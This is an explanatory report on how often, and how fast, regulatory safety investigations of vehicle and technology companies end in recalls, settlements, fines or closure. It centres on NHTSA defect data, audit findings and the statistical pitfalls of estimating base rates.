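# Base rates for how safety investigations of technology and vehicle companies end

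## How a safety investigation opens, proceeds and ends

A safety investigation is a public authority's inquiry into whether a company's product or service endangers people or breaks a law that protects them. In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) investigates vehicles, including the software that drives some of them. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and state attorneys general investigate products and online services under consumer-protection law. In Britain, the communications regulator Ofcom investigates online platforms under the Online Safety Act. In the European Union, the European Commission investigates large platforms under the Digital Services Act. Any of these authorities can investigate a company that builds an AI system, depending on what the system does.

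A forecaster who wants to predict how and when an open formal investigation will end usually starts with the *base rate*, the share of past cases of a given kind that ended in a given way. Past cases are hard to count because authorities differ in what they call an investigation and in how much of their work they make public.

### Vehicle defects

NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation starts with the more than 6,000 complaints it receives from vehicle owners each month, and with the claims of death or injury, warranty figures and dealer repair bulletins that manufacturers must submit. According to NHTSA's *Risk-Based Processes for Safety Defect Analysis and Management of Recalls* (2020), staff rank problems by severity and frequency, and rank faults that give no warning higher. On the agency's sample matrix, a fault that could kill is rated red at the second of five frequency levels if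 it gives no warning, but only at the fourth if the driver would notice something wrong first.

Few problems go on to a formal investigation. In 2019 the office received 75,267 complaints, oversaw 966 recalls and counted 88 formal investigations. A recall is a manufacturer's formal notice of a safety defect with a free remedy, which may be a software update. NHTSA attributes the gap to its regular talks with manufacturers, many of which start a recall before the office opens an investigation. Defects that companies concede quickly therefore tend not to be investigated formally. The cases that are investigated may well be the disputed or unclear ones, although the agency gives no figures that would test this.

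The 88 investigations that NHTSA reports for 2019 probably include cases from earlier years, because the agency also reports opening 37 new investigations that year. The inspector general of the US Transportation Department (2023), in *NHTSA Has Not Fully Established and Applied Its Risk-Based Process*, repeated the 88 as the number of cases opened, but the list from which the auditors drew their sample held only 69 cases for 2018 and 2019 together. Dividing by 88 instead of 37 would change a rate by a factor of more than two.

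Members of the public can also ask for an investigation by filing a defect petition, which NHTSA must grant or deny within 120 days. One petition, received on September 23, 2026, alleged with links to three videos that Tesla's driverless taxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) shows that the office opened a file on it in October. At this stage the agency is deciding only whether to look further, so a headline about a new "probe" can mean little. The 120 days run out in late January 2027, but the decision could come much later, since the inspector general found that the agency took 695 days to deny one petition.

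The defect investigation itself normally starts with a preliminary evaluation. The investigator writes a public opening summary, sends the manufacturer a letter requesting technical data and complaint records, and studies the reply. The office aims to finish this stage within 120 days. If the case needs more work, the office upgrades it to an engineering analysis, with a target of 365 days. Engineers may then test vehicles at the agency's research center, survey owners or send questions to other manufacturers. The office misses both targets far more often than it meets them.

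If the engineers find a defect and the manufacturer refuses to act, a panel of agency experts reviews the case, and the office can send a letter requesting a recall. The agency can then announce an initial decision that a defect exists, invite comment at a public meeting, and either order a recall or publish a notice that it is closing the case. (The legal site FindLaw has the regulations for these steps, under *Initial determinations and public meetings* and *Final decisions*.) The Justice Department can go to court to compel a recall. Cases ordinarily end well before this point, when the manufacturer files a recall report during the investigation. NHTSA calls this an "influenced recall", and most headlines saying that the agency has forced a recall refer to one of these.

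The letters at the start of a case number give its type: DP for a defect petition, PE for a preliminary evaluation, EA for an engineering analysis. Other types concern a company's legal duties. In a recall query (RQ), NHTSA checks whether an earlier recall fixed the problem and covered enough vehicles. In a timeliness query (TQ), it checks whether the manufacturer reported a defect soon enough. The agency's guide describes an audit query (AQ) as a check on routine safety reporting, but in September 2026 NHTSA used one to examine how Tesla had certified the Cybercab, a taxi with no steering wheel or brake pedal, as meeting federal standards (NHTSA's *OVSC Resume* (2026)). An audit query can open without a suspected defect, and the recall rate of preliminary evaluations is a poor guide to how it will end.

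A single problem can pass through several case numbers. Ford recalled pickup trucks whose tailgates opened while the trucks were moving, and the office closed its preliminary evaluation. It later opened a recall query into whether Ford's remedy was good enough. An inquiry into Range Rover doors that opened on the road began as a recall query, became an engineering analysis and led to two recalls. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) describes a similar case at Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company. Waymo recalled its vehicles in December 2025 because they could pass stopped school buses. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, noting that most of the incidents came after Waymo said it had finished the software update. For a forecaster, whether there will be a recall is therefore a separate question from whether the matter will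 be over.

The recall and the close of the investigation also have separate dates. When the inspector general criticized the agency's slowness, Sophie Shulman, then its deputy administrator, replied that NHTSA does not wait for an investigation to close before holding a manufacturer responsible for fixing a defect (Insurance Journal's *Report Says NHTSA Fails to Meet Internal Timelines in Defect Probes* (2023)). So even when an investigation is long, the recall may have come early.

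### Consumer protection

An FTC consumer-protection case usually begins without public notice. Staff send a civil investigative demand, a compulsory request for documents and testimony that, unlike the FTC's subpoenas, can also require written reports and answers to questions. The company may ask the Commission to narrow or cancel the demand, and the Commission may ask a federal court to enforce it. In an overview of its powers, the FTC (2025) distinguishes these demands from orders under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which also compel answers but can be used for a general study of an industry, so receiving one does not necessarily mean a company is under suspicion.

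To bring a case, the commissioners must have "reason to believe" that the company is breaking or has broken the law. They can then issue an administrative complaint or sue in federal court. A company that settles an administrative complaint signs a consent agreement without admitting liability and gives up judicial review. The Commission takes public comment on the proposed consent order for thirty days before deciding whether to make it final. A company that contests the complaint goes to trial before an administrative law judge, and may appeal to the full Commission and then to a federal court of appeals.

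The FTC needs a court to obtain civil penalties, and a first offense of ordinary deception does not carry them. The company must generally have violated an existing order, a trade rule or a statute that provides for penalties. A first consent order over a deceptive claim may therefore impose duties but no penalty, with a large payment only if the company breaks the order. State attorneys general also use civil investigative demands, and the penalties available to them vary by state.

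Staff who drop a case may send the company a closing letter. For example, the FTC (2019) told TV Liquidator that it would not continue its investigation, after staff reviewed how the company qualified its claims about where products came from. This is an informal fix, in which the company changes something without a recall, order or signed commitment.

### Platforms in Britain and the European Union

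Ofcom's case against the social network X over its AI chatbot, Grok, shows how fast a British investigation can open. Users had been making sexualized images of real people with Grok. Ofcom contacted X on January 5, 2026, gave it until January 9 to explain, and opened a formal investigation on January 12. On January 15, X said it had put measures in place to stop the practice. Ofcom (2026) welcomed the change but kept the investigation open to find out what had gone wrong, whereas the FTC might have ended a case after an informal fix like this.

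Ofcom then gathers evidence and, if it thinks the company has failed in its duties, issues a provisional decision. The company can respond before Ofcom makes a final decision, which can require changes and impose a fine of up to £18 million or 10% of the company's qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. If a very serious failure continues, Ofcom can ask a court to order internet providers to block the service or payment companies to withdraw from it.

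The European Commission follows a similar order under the Digital Services Act. It opens formal proceedings, sends the company preliminary findings if it suspects a breach, hears the reply, and may then adopt a decision with a fine of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover. The company can also offer commitments, and if the Commission accepts them and makes them binding, the case on those points ends without a finding of breach. The Act sets no deadline for any of these steps.

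### The possible endings

| Ending | What happens | Who uses it | What may accompany or follow it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | The manufacturer notifies owners of a safety defect and offers a free remedy | NHTSA | A fine; a recall query |
| Consent order or consent decree | The company agrees to binding duties; an agency issues the order, a court enters the decree | FTC, state attorneys general, NHTSA | A payment; penalties if the company breaks the terms |
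| Fine | The company pays a penalty | All, in some US cases only through a court | An order to change the product |
| Commitments | The company makes promises that become binding, with no finding of breach | European Commission | A fine if the company breaks them |
| Informal fix | The company changes its conduct without a recall, order or signed commitment | All | Closure, or a case that continues anyway |
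| Lawsuit | The authority takes the company to court | FTC, states, Justice Department for NHTSA | A decree, a judgment or a dismissal |
| Closure without action | The authority stops and requires nothing | All | A new case if evidence appears |

Several of these endings can occur together. Mercedes-Benz, for example, had both recalls and a fine. NHTSA imposed a $20 million civil penalty before closing its audit query into how the company handled the recalls. A lawsuit is a stage rather than an ending, and it often leads to a consent decree. Other endings exclude each other. A case that closes without action cannot also have produced a recall, and commitments rule out a breach decision on the same charge for as long as the company keeps them.

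Some cases don't fit neatly into any row. Isuzu trucks with automatic transmissions could move when their drivers tried to stop, and NHTSA closed its preliminary evaluation after Isuzu issued a repair bulletin and told owners about it. NHTSA calls such steps "field actions". The inspector general points out that the agency has never defined the term, which people use for recalls, service campaigns and extended warranties. Anyone counting outcomes has to decide whether to group the Isuzu case with the recalls or with the informal fixes, and state that choice.

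NHTSA can close a case without action even when the problem is real. It investigated Jeep Grand Cherokees and Dodge Durangos in which a seat-belt guide cracked in ordinary use and left the belt slack. It closed the case because occupants could notice the problem, failures were declining and it knew of no resulting injuries. NHTSA may also "suspend" a case when it has too little information, and under the rule in FindLaw's *Monthly reports* a suspended case closes automatically after 60 days unless new information emerges.

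FTC staff may close a case for practical reasons even when they are concerned that the company broke the law, according to a blog post quoted by CDIA (2021), a credit-reporting trade association. The page of FTC's *closing letters* lists the Commission's priorities and the best use of its resources among the reasons for closing a case. An older FTC page, *Closing Letters*, states that an investigation does not mean a violation occurred.

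### Base rates, reference classes and open cases

Suppose a regulator has opened 20 investigations of delivery robots. Eight ended in a recall, four closed without action, and eight are still running. For the eight still running, called *open cases*, the forecaster knows how long each has lasted so far but not how it will end.

Dividing the eight recalls by all 20 cases gives a base rate of 40%, which is right only if none of the open cases leads to a recall. Dividing by the 12 finished cases gives 67%, which assumes that the open cases will turn out like the finished ones. If companies that accept a recall settle quickly and doubtful cases take longer, 67% is too high. The eventual share could be anywhere from 40% to 80%, depending on how the eight open cases end. Average durations calculated from finished cases have a similar problem, because they leave out slow cases that are still open.

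Real records also include many unfinished cases. Of the 27 cases from 2018 and 2019 that the inspector general sampled, 11 were still open when the auditors did their analysis. By January 2026, Ofcom had opened investigations into more than 90 platforms and issued six fines, but the Act's duties had been in force for less than a year, so a "fine rate" of 7% would mostly reflect how recently the cases had opened.

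The 20 robot cases are the *reference class*, the set of past cases that the forecaster has chosen as comparable. If the new case involves a robot that injured a pedestrian, the only five of the 20 that involved an injury are closer matches. Three of those ended in a recall, one closed without action and one is open. But three recalls out of four finished cases is weak evidence, because a single different result would have made the share 50% or 100%. Narrowing the class makes the cases more similar to the new one but leaves fewer of them, and there is no general rule for how far to narrow it.

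A reference class can also go out of date. NHTSA reorganized its defects office in 2016 and has since relied more on early talks with manufacturers, so older cases are less comparable. However, *Open for Business*, by the law firm Sidley, found that the agency had announced no significant change in its investigation policy since the second Trump administration began.

### What regulators publish

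NHTSA publishes the most useful records for a forecaster. Its monthly report lists every defect investigation it opened, closed or suspended, along with those still pending, and the public may inspect the files of closed and suspended cases (CustomsMobile's *Availability of files*). The agency also posts opening and closing summaries on its website. The inspector general checked 13 preliminary evaluations and found that more than half lacked at least one document the agency should have posted, but a forecaster can still count both the successes and the failures. Ofcom also keeps a public list of its enforcement actions, and the European Commission announces the formal proceedings it opens under the Digital Services Act.

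The FTC ordinarily keeps the existence of an investigation secret. Its policy allows it to confirm a non-merger investigation if the company has already disclosed it in a press release or public filing. Otherwise, outsiders learn of an investigation when it leads to a complaint or consent order, so they can count the orders but not the investigations that closed without action. A forecaster who used only announced settlements would wrongly conclude that nearly every FTC investigation ends in one.

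The closing letters fill only part of that gap. The Commission's online list had 713 entries in April 2026, but staff do not write a letter for every case they drop, and the letters they publish are unrepresentative. According to the law firm Kelley Drye's *FTC Closing Letter Addresses Management of Consumer Reviews*, almost all the 2020 letters concerned "Made in USA" claims, which are of little use in predicting how an investigation of a chatbot company will end.

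## What the complete record of US vehicle investigations shows

*Unveiling Regulatory Operations*, by Damavandi and Astvansh, is the best starting point for a base rate. It uses NHTSA's opening and closing summaries to compile the agency's investigations from January 2009 to May 2021, including those that led to no action. The paper was published in an operations-management journal in 2025, with two spreadsheets of the cases.

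### How Damavandi and Astvansh collected the cases

The two researchers downloaded NHTSA's file of investigations on May 31, 2022. It held 690 case numbers that NHTSA had opened or closed since the start of 2009, and they found an opening or closing summary for 650 of them. Assistants downloaded the documents by hand, with the Internet Archive as a backup. Most of the summaries were images, which the team converted to text and copied into spreadsheets. The researchers checked several hundred rows and found no copying errors.

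During the period, NHTSA opened 628 of these cases and closed 577. Of the 628 it opened, it closed 555 and had not yet closed the other 73. It also closed 22 cases that it had opened before the period began. The cases concerned 187 manufacturers. Of the opened cases, 58% involved fewer than 100,000 vehicles and 15% involved more than 500,000.

To determine whether a case led to a recall, the study matched the case number to the recall numbers in NHTSA's investigation file. The outcome column therefore depends on the accuracy of NHTSA's records, which the row checks could not test. The study cites a claim by AutoAp, a company that sells recall-management software, that about 30% of NHTSA's recall entries could contain inaccuracies. AutoAp has a commercial reason to publicize such errors, and many of them, such as a wrong mailing date, would not affect whether a recall took place.

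### A recall in 54% of closed cases

Of the 577 closed investigations, 309 had at least one recall, a base rate of 54%. Of those 309, 223 had exactly one recall and 86 had several. The other 268 investigations had none.

The 73 open cases could change this figure only a little. Adding them to the 577 gives 650 cases, and the share that led to a recall would be 48% if none of the 73 did and 59% if all of them did.

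The 54% is a share of cases, not recalls. The closed cases produced 914 recalls, or about 1.6 per case, but 111 of them came from a single equipment query (a type of case that concerns parts), numbered EQ10007. That case raises the average, which makes it a poor guide to how many recalls the next investigation will produce.

The 268 cases without a recall include petitions that NHTSA denied, cases it closed because it found no defect, preliminary evaluations it closed and continued under another number, and informal fixes such as Isuzu's repair bulletin. A company may therefore have acted even where the data show no recall. Damavandi and Astvansh did not publish a breakdown of these cases, but readers could sort them using the closing summaries in the spreadsheets.

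The 54% may also be somewhat too high, because a recall query starts from a recall that has already happened. In October 2026, for example, NHTSA opened a query, RQ26005, into six 2025 recalls for loose hardware in truck and bus battery packs. If NHTSA's file attaches those recalls to the query, matching by number would count them as outcomes of the query even though they prompted it. Damavandi and Astvansh treat all the recalls they matched as outcomes and do not report how many came before the investigation opened.

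A forecaster would most want to know the recall rate for each type of case, especially preliminary evaluations, but neither the paper nor its supplement reports these rates. Of the 577 cases, 340 are preliminary evaluations, 71 are engineering analyses, and 166 are defect petitions and audit, equipment and recall queries. Based on the totals alone, the recall rate for preliminary evaluations could be anywhere from 21% (72 of 340), if every other case had a recall, to 91% (309 of 340), if no other case did.

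The true rate must lie well inside those limits, and anyone can calculate it. The spreadsheets list each case's type and recalls, and an accompanying website draws charts and tables of the variables. For newer cases, the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Investigations Data* (2024) is a free download of NHTSA's investigations, updated as recently as November 2026. The calculation keeps one row per case number, groups the rows by the number's first two letters, excludes open cases, and counts how many of the rest have a recall number.

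According to Sidley, NHTSA finds no defect in response to most petitions, which are one of the smaller groups. If petitions have a recall rate below 54%, the other types together must have a rate above it.

### How long the cases lasted

The median investigation took 212 days from opening to closing. The average was 320 days because a minority of cases took much longer. The shortest case was a petition from the Center for Auto Safety, an advocacy group, which NHTSA denied on the day it opened the file. The longest took 3,221 days, almost nine years, and was an audit query about how Navistar, a truck maker that had acquired the Monaco motorhome business, handled an earlier recall of Monaco's products.

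| | All types | Preliminary evaluations | Engineering analyses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened | 628 | 354 | 89 |
| Closed | 577 | 340 | 71 |
| Complaints to NHTSA at opening (mean) | 44 | 33 | 105 |
| Days from opening to closing (mean) | 320 | 203 | 539 |
| Days by which the recall preceded the closing (mean) | 164 | 3 | 66 |

Both main types ran far past the office's targets of 120 and 365 days. The figures imply that the 166 other cases averaged about 466 days, longer than preliminary evaluations, even though they include the short petitions. The 203-day figure for preliminary evaluations is therefore a poor guide to how long a recall query or an audit query will take.

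The 539-day average for an engineering analysis excludes time spent in the first stage. Adding the averages for both stages gives about 742 days, or two years, for an investigation that goes through both. This total is rough because the cases NHTSA upgrades may spend more or less time in the first stage than other cases do.

These averages are probably too low for a new case. The median duration rose over the period. Damavandi and Astvansh had expected extra money from a 2015 transport law, the FAST Act, to reverse the trend, but it did not. Averages were also longer in the inspector general's sample of cases from 2018 and 2019, reported in *NHTSA Has Not Fully Established and Applied Its Risk-Based Process*.

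The averages also leave out cases that had not ended. The *2021 Automotive Defect & Recall Report* (2021), by the American advisory firm Stout, counted 48 open defect investigations at the end of 2020. Of the 18 engineering analyses, 15 had been open for more than a year and the oldest for 14 years. Half of the 30 preliminary evaluations had also been open for more than a year. NHTSA closed only 12 defect investigations in 2020, and at that pace it would have needed four years to close the 48.

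In 290 of the 309 cases with a recall, a recall came before NHTSA closed the investigation. The typical interval is unclear. The paper's text gives an average of 104 days and a median of 164, while its table gives 164 as the average, so the two numbers seem to be switched in one place. The overall average also appears to count a case once for each of its recalls, which would give EQ10007 far too much weight. The averages for the two main types of investigation are more useful, at 3 days for preliminary evaluations and 66 days for engineering analyses.

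NHTSA often closes a preliminary evaluation when it learns that the manufacturer has started a recall, so the two events come close together. The average gap is 3 days, but a few recalls came long after the closing. Across all types of investigation, the latest came 1,811 days afterwards, nearly five years.

In the remarks Insurance Journal reported defending NHTSA's slow investigations, Sophie Shulman was right that the agency does not wait until an investigation closes to get a defect fixed. But for most owners, a long investigation still meant a late recall. If an engineering analysis lasts 539 days and the recall comes 66 days before the end, the recall comes about 470 days after the analysis begins. (This too is approximate, because the 539 days include analyses without a recall.) A forecaster predicting a recall by a certain date can subtract only a few days or a couple of months from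 the typical duration.

### One defect, several case numbers

When NHTSA upgrades a preliminary evaluation to an engineering analysis, it closes the first case and opens a new one. A single suspected defect then appears in the record as two closed investigations, at most one of which directly produces a recall. The share of investigations that end in a recall is therefore lower than the share of suspected defects that do.

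Stout counted one engineering analysis, which concerned visibility, and 11 preliminary evaluations among the cases NHTSA closed in 2020. Six of the 11 preliminary evaluations led to recalls, three closed without a recall or an upgrade, and NHTSA upgraded the other two. The recall rate for preliminary evaluations therefore depends on how the two upgraded cases are counted.

- Six of 11 is 55%. This treats the two upgrades as failures, although NHTSA upgraded them because it wanted to look more closely.
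- Six of nine is 67%. This leaves the upgrades out, as if they had never existed.
- If both upgraded cases eventually led to a recall, eight of the 11 suspected defects would have done so, or 73%.

Suppose that one of the two did. Then seven of 11 defects ended in a recall, or 64%. But the record would contain 13 closed investigations, the 11 preliminary evaluations and the two analyses, and seven of 13 is 54%. (That this equals the rate in the large data set is a coincidence.)

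Let *r* be the share of preliminary evaluations that end directly in a recall, *u* the share that NHTSA upgrades, and *q* the share of upgraded cases that end in a recall. The recall rate per defect is *r* + *uq*. The rate per investigation is (*r* + *uq*) / (1 + *u*), because each upgrade counts as another investigation. The more often an agency upgrades, the further apart the two rates are.

NHTSA opened 354 preliminary evaluations and 89 engineering analyses in the period, so it upgraded at most about a quarter of the evaluations. Not every engineering analysis is an upgrade. Sidley found that three of the four that NHTSA opened between mid-March and November 2025 were upgrades, while the fourth, into counterfeit airbag inflators that had killed several people, began as an engineering analysis.

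If all 71 closed analyses began as preliminary evaluations in the same data, the 577 investigations would represent only 506 separate matters, and 309 of 506 is 61%. The 309 would contain duplicates if NHTSA's file connected a recall to both the analysis and the earlier evaluation. An evaluation closes when it is upgraded, so a recall that came out of the analysis would be dated after the evaluation closed. Only 19 of the 309 cases had no recall before they closed, so there could be at most 19 duplicates. Removing all 19 leaves 290 of 506, or 57%. If only three quarters of the analyses were upgrades, as in Sidley's small sample, the result is between 55% and 59%.

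The rate per suspected defect was therefore probably a few points higher than 54%. The correction matters more for a single open case. An upgrade counts as a "no" if the question is whether a particular preliminary evaluation will close with a recall. But it makes an eventual recall for the defect more likely, because NHTSA has decided that the problem deserves engineering work.

A researcher could get an exact answer from the spreadsheets. One column lists what prompted each case, and if that was an earlier investigation, the column contains its number. The researcher could use these numbers to match each evaluation with the analysis that followed and count the pair once.

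One problem can also become several cases without an upgrade. Waymo's school-bus problem has had a preliminary evaluation, a recall and then a recall query. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an engineering analysis, EA26007, after 701 complaints about Honda and Acura vehicles whose engines would not restart after an automatic stop. It already had another, EA25004, on similar failures in the same vehicles, except those of the 2026 model year. The agency says the root causes appear to differ. The record would count the outcomes of the two analyses separately, although they would hardly be independent, so a count of cases makes the evidence look a little stronger than it is.

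### Recalls without an investigation

Manufacturers carry out most recalls without any formal investigation. In 2019, when NHTSA oversaw 966 recalls, it opened 37 new cases by its own count and 34 by that of Damavandi and Astvansh. That is roughly 26 recalls for each new case. (Dividing by the doubtful figure of 88 would give 11.)

The paper's supplement covers a much longer period. In August 2024, NHTSA's file contained 28,231 recalls. It listed the manufacturer as the origin of 83% and NHTSA's defects or compliance office as the origin of 17%. Of the 2,120 recalls from January 2009 to May 2018 in a related data set, 262 (12%) originated with one of those offices.

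A recall that follows a few difficult meetings with NHTSA, but no formal case, may well be recorded as the manufacturer's, so the 83% may overstate the share of recalls that companies made entirely on their own. NHTSA says such meetings also largely explain why recalls rose while formal investigations fell.

The 54% is therefore the chance of a recall once NHTSA has opened a formal case, and it depends on which problems the agency lets get that far. Suppose NHTSA notices 100 possible defects in a year. Manufacturers agree to recalls for 50 of them after some meetings, and staff drop another 20 because the evidence is thin. NHTSA opens formal cases on the other 30, and 16 of these end in a recall. The recall rate would be 53% for formal cases but 66% for all 100 possible defects.

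Now suppose the agency had opened a case on all 100 problems at the start. The base rate would be 66%. If it had opened cases only on the 30 disputed problems and the 20 thin ones, the rate would be 32%. If it had opened them only on the disputed and quickly conceded ones, the rate would be 83%. The base rate can therefore change a lot depending on which cases the agency opens, even if manufacturers behave the same way.

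Something like this seems to have happened over the decades. ForCar's *NHTSA Opened 537 Defect Investigations in the Early 1990s*, an analysis of NHTSA's files that a commercial car-data site published in November 2026, gives the share of investigations that ended in a recall as 13% for those opened between 1972 and 1989, 32% for 1990 to 2004, and 50% for 2005 to 2014. In the early 1990s, NHTSA opened 537 preliminary evaluations in five years, more than the number of recalls in ForCar's database for the same years. Many of those cases must have been weak ones that the office would not open today. (Gaps in the oldest records may also explain part of the low early rates.)

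ForCar argues that the cases still being opened are increasingly the disputed ones. That is plausible and fits the long durations, but it doesn't explain why the share ending in a recall rose and then stayed near one half. If manufacturers were only conceding the easy cases earlier, that share should have fallen. The most likely explanation is that, before opening an investigation, the office now filters out both the cases that are easy to concede and those that are easy to dismiss.

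Most of this does not matter to a forecaster whose case is already open, since the case has passed the filter. It does matter if the case was opened for an unusual reason. Sidley mentions a 2025 preliminary evaluation of a driverless operator that NHTSA opened solely because of a media report, with no crash and no complaints. The company may have had little chance to concede anything beforehand, so the chance of an early recall could be higher than 54%. But the evidence could just as well turn out to be thin.

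### From 2022 to 2026

Damavandi and Astvansh's data end in May 2021, but by a rough count, three quarters of their cases date from before 2016, when the office reorganized. NHTSA opened 65 investigations in 2015 and 28 in 2016, and the number stayed low until the end of the record. The 54% may therefore not hold for investigations opened since 2016, including those opened after May 2021.

No single source has a consistent yearly count for the later period, so this paragraph combines several partial counts. ForCar counted 111 preliminary evaluations from 2020 to 2024. Case numbers in RecallCheck's *NHTSA Investigations*, a site that republishes NHTSA's cases, had reached PE24032 by November 5, 2024, which suggests 32 preliminary evaluations that year and about 20 a year for the four years before. The new administration opened four investigations by the end of March 2025, compared with 19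 in the same quarter of 2024, according to the law firm Reinhart's *As Recalls Slow & Rulemaking Stalls, What's Next*. NHTSA's *Office of Defects Investigation Quarterly Metrics* shows a recovery after that, with 5, 10, 14 and 9 new investigations in the four quarters from April 2025 to March 2026.

| Period | New investigations | What the count covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 65 | All types (Damavandi and Astvansh) |
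| 2016 | 28 | All types (Damavandi and Astvansh) |
| 2019 | 34 | All types (Damavandi and Astvansh) |
| 2020 | 12 | All types (Damavandi and Astvansh) |
| January–May 2021 | 18 | All types (Damavandi and Astvansh) |
| 2024, to November 5 | 32 | Preliminary evaluations only (RecallCheck) |
| 2025 | At least 33 | NHTSA's quarterly totals, with Reinhart's figure for January–March |
| 2026, to early December | 36 | Preliminary evaluations, engineering analyses, recall queries and petitions (NHTSA) |

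Recalls have not slowed as new investigations have. The quarterly counts add up to 1,004 recalls in 2025, a little more than in 2019 and about 30 for each new investigation. Most recalls still happen without an investigation.

ForCar is also the only source with a recall rate for recent cases. It counted 287 investigations opened between 2015 and 2026, of which 46% ended in a recall, compared with 50% for the decade before. With 287 cases, chance could move the share by about six percentage points in either direction, so the drop from 50% to 46% is not evidence of a real change. The gap between 46% and 54% is not evidence of one either, because the two counts cover different years and may use different rules.

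ForCar does not explain how it selected or classified cases, which is a more serious problem than the sample size. The counts in the table above already come to about 258 cases, with nothing for 2017, 2018, 2022, 2023 or the second half of 2021, so a total of 287 for the whole period is too low to include every case. ForCar probably left out some types of case, or those that were still open. If it left out open cases, the 46% is a rate for finished cases, like that of Damavandi and Astvansh. If it counted them as cases without a recall, the 46% is lower than the rate for finished cases. For example, if 50 of the 287 were open, 56% of the finished ones would have had a recall.

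Investigations clearly take longer than they used to. ForCar's median was 135 days for investigations opened between 2005 and 2014, and 378 days for those opened since. Two recent preliminary evaluations also ran long. NHTSA's *Closing Resume ODI Report Identification Numbers* (2026) shows that one, on windshield-wiper failures, lasted 316 days. NHTSA closed the other, on steering parts that fractured, after 301 days. Both took about 50% longer than the average preliminary evaluation in the older data, and they were probably among the faster cases from 2025, since they had already closed by spring 2026. For a new investigation, a recall rate of about one half is still a reasonable forecast, but a median of over a year is a better estimate than the old 212 days.

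The mix of cases has also shifted. Between mid-March and November 2025, 17 of the 28 investigations that Sidley counted (61%) were preliminary evaluations, close to the 59% in the closed cases of the older record. By early December 2026, the highest case numbers in NHTSA's register were PE26009 for preliminary evaluations, DP26014 for petitions, EA26007 and RQ26006. If NHTSA numbers its cases without gaps, as it appears to, that makes 36 cases, of which a quarter are preliminary evaluations and almost 40% are petitions.

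Applying the 54% to the 22 cases that are not petitions gives about 12 with a recall. This leaves out the 14 petitions because NHTSA denies most of them. When it grants one, it opens a separate investigation, and any recall would normally belong to that investigation. Applying the same rate to all 36 cases would give about 19.

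## Audits and statistical studies of why cases differ

An average gives the same forecast for every open case, but some cases close within weeks and others run for years. To find out why cases differ, government auditors have read the files of a few dozen NHTSA cases, and business researchers have statistically analyzed hundreds of investigations and recalls.

### The inspector general's 2023 audit

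*NHTSA Has Not Fully Established and Applied Its Risk-Based Process* is based on audit work from May 2021 to March 2023. The auditors took a random sample of 27 from their list of 69 cases from 2018 and 2019. They skipped 2020, when the office introduced new procedures, and picked eight of the 31 cases from 2021. This second sample was not random, because they chose cases opened early in the year so that there would be more work to review.

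The auditors held each case to the office's own target or, for petitions, to the legal limit. The office had no written procedure for audit queries, so the auditors applied 120 days to those too. In the first sample, 26 of the 27 cases missed the deadline, as did seven of the eight in the second.

| Average days open | Deadline | 2018–2019 sample | 2021 sample | Complete record to May 2021 (closed cases) |
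|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary evaluations | 120 | 617 | 296 | 203 |
| Engineering analyses | 365 | 1,001 | 307 | 539 |
| Recall queries | 120 | 488 | none sampled | not published |
| Audit queries | 120 | 1,053 | none sampled | not published |
| Defect petitions | 120 | 339 | 175 | not published |

The case summaries at the end of the audit list 27 case numbers for 2018 and 2019: 13 preliminary evaluations, five engineering analyses, and three each of petitions, audit queries and recall queries. If these 27 are the sample, as the total suggests, the 1,001-day figure comes from only five cases. The average for all 27 would be about 690 days, more than twice the 320 days in the complete record.

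### Why the audit's averages are so much longer

Part of the gap reflects a real increase in how long investigations take. The complete record starts in 2009, when investigations were shorter, while the auditors sampled only 2018 and 2019. ForCar's medians show the same increase. A forecaster shouldn't correct for this part of the gap, since a case open in 2026 has more in common with cases from the later years.

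Because the sample is small, one unusual case could shift the averages in either direction. With five engineering analyses, one case that runs 1,000 days longer raises the average by 200 days. The 27 cases also cover only about 19 separate matters, because eight pairs each concern the same problem, such as the preliminary evaluation and the engineering analysis of steering linkages that came apart on Ram pickups.

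For the 11 cases that were still open, the auditors could count only the days so far. The audit's averages are therefore longer than an average of only the closed cases would have been, but shorter than the sample's eventual average. Suppose that one case closed after 200 days, another closed after 400, and a third is still open after 900. The closed cases average 300 days, and including the third raises the average to 500. The final average will be higher than 500 because the third case hasn't finished.

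The averages in the complete record are too low for the opposite reason, since they leave out unfinished cases altogether.

The shorter times in the 2021 sample are weak evidence of improvement. Four of the eight cases were still open, and a case that NHTSA opened in early 2021 could not have lasted much more than two years by the time the audit ended. The 307-day figure for engineering analyses comes from a single case. A preliminary evaluation that opens now will likely last between 203 days, the figure from the older record, and 617 days, the figure from the audit. About a year is a sensible middle estimate.

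### What staff said about the delays

Staff told the auditors that they had limited resources and an unprecedented increase in letters to answer. Managers took time to review documents and approve decisions, and the office's leaders wanted more time to phrase petition denials tactfully. Manufacturers asked for extensions, and negotiations with them over a remedy could last years. One investigator said that a case from April 2018 was still open after more than three years because the office and the manufacturer had not agreed on a resolution.

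Some delays came from poor communication inside the office. In April 2021, a manufacturer asked for more time to answer an information request due in June. Managers agreed that month but did not tell the investigator, and the office did not draft the memorandum recording the extension until October.

Outsiders can see few of these causes while a case is open. Their most useful evidence is the correspondence with the manufacturer, which NHTSA puts in the public file after removing confidential information. An information request that has gone unanswered for months is a good reason to expect the case to close late.

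NHTSA objected that the auditors had mostly found missing paperwork and missed internal deadlines, and that neither proved its safety work inadequate. It repeated that it does not wait until a case closes to secure a fix, and wrote that it may keep a case open after a recall to check the remedy or oversee a consent order. But the average gaps between recall and closing in the complete record were short, which suggests that such long oversight was not typical of preliminary evaluations or engineering analyses.

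The auditors also found cases where the office's informal approach had delayed the fix. In one, the office gave a manufacturer three months to get more vehicles repaired under a service bulletin, which does not require NHTSA to notify owners. The office later decided to investigate anyway, and the auditors concluded that the recall had come late as a result. In another, the office declined to open an investigation because it expected the manufacturer to act, but four months later the manufacturer had done nothing and could not remember the discussion.

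### Earlier audits and the current targets

The inspector general had raised similar concerns before. According to Department of Transportation testimony to the Senate after General Motors' 2014 recall of faulty ignition switches, there had been three audits of NHTSA's defect work since 2002. The 2011 audit found that most of the investigations it reviewed had missed much the same targets, and that the office had not recorded why.

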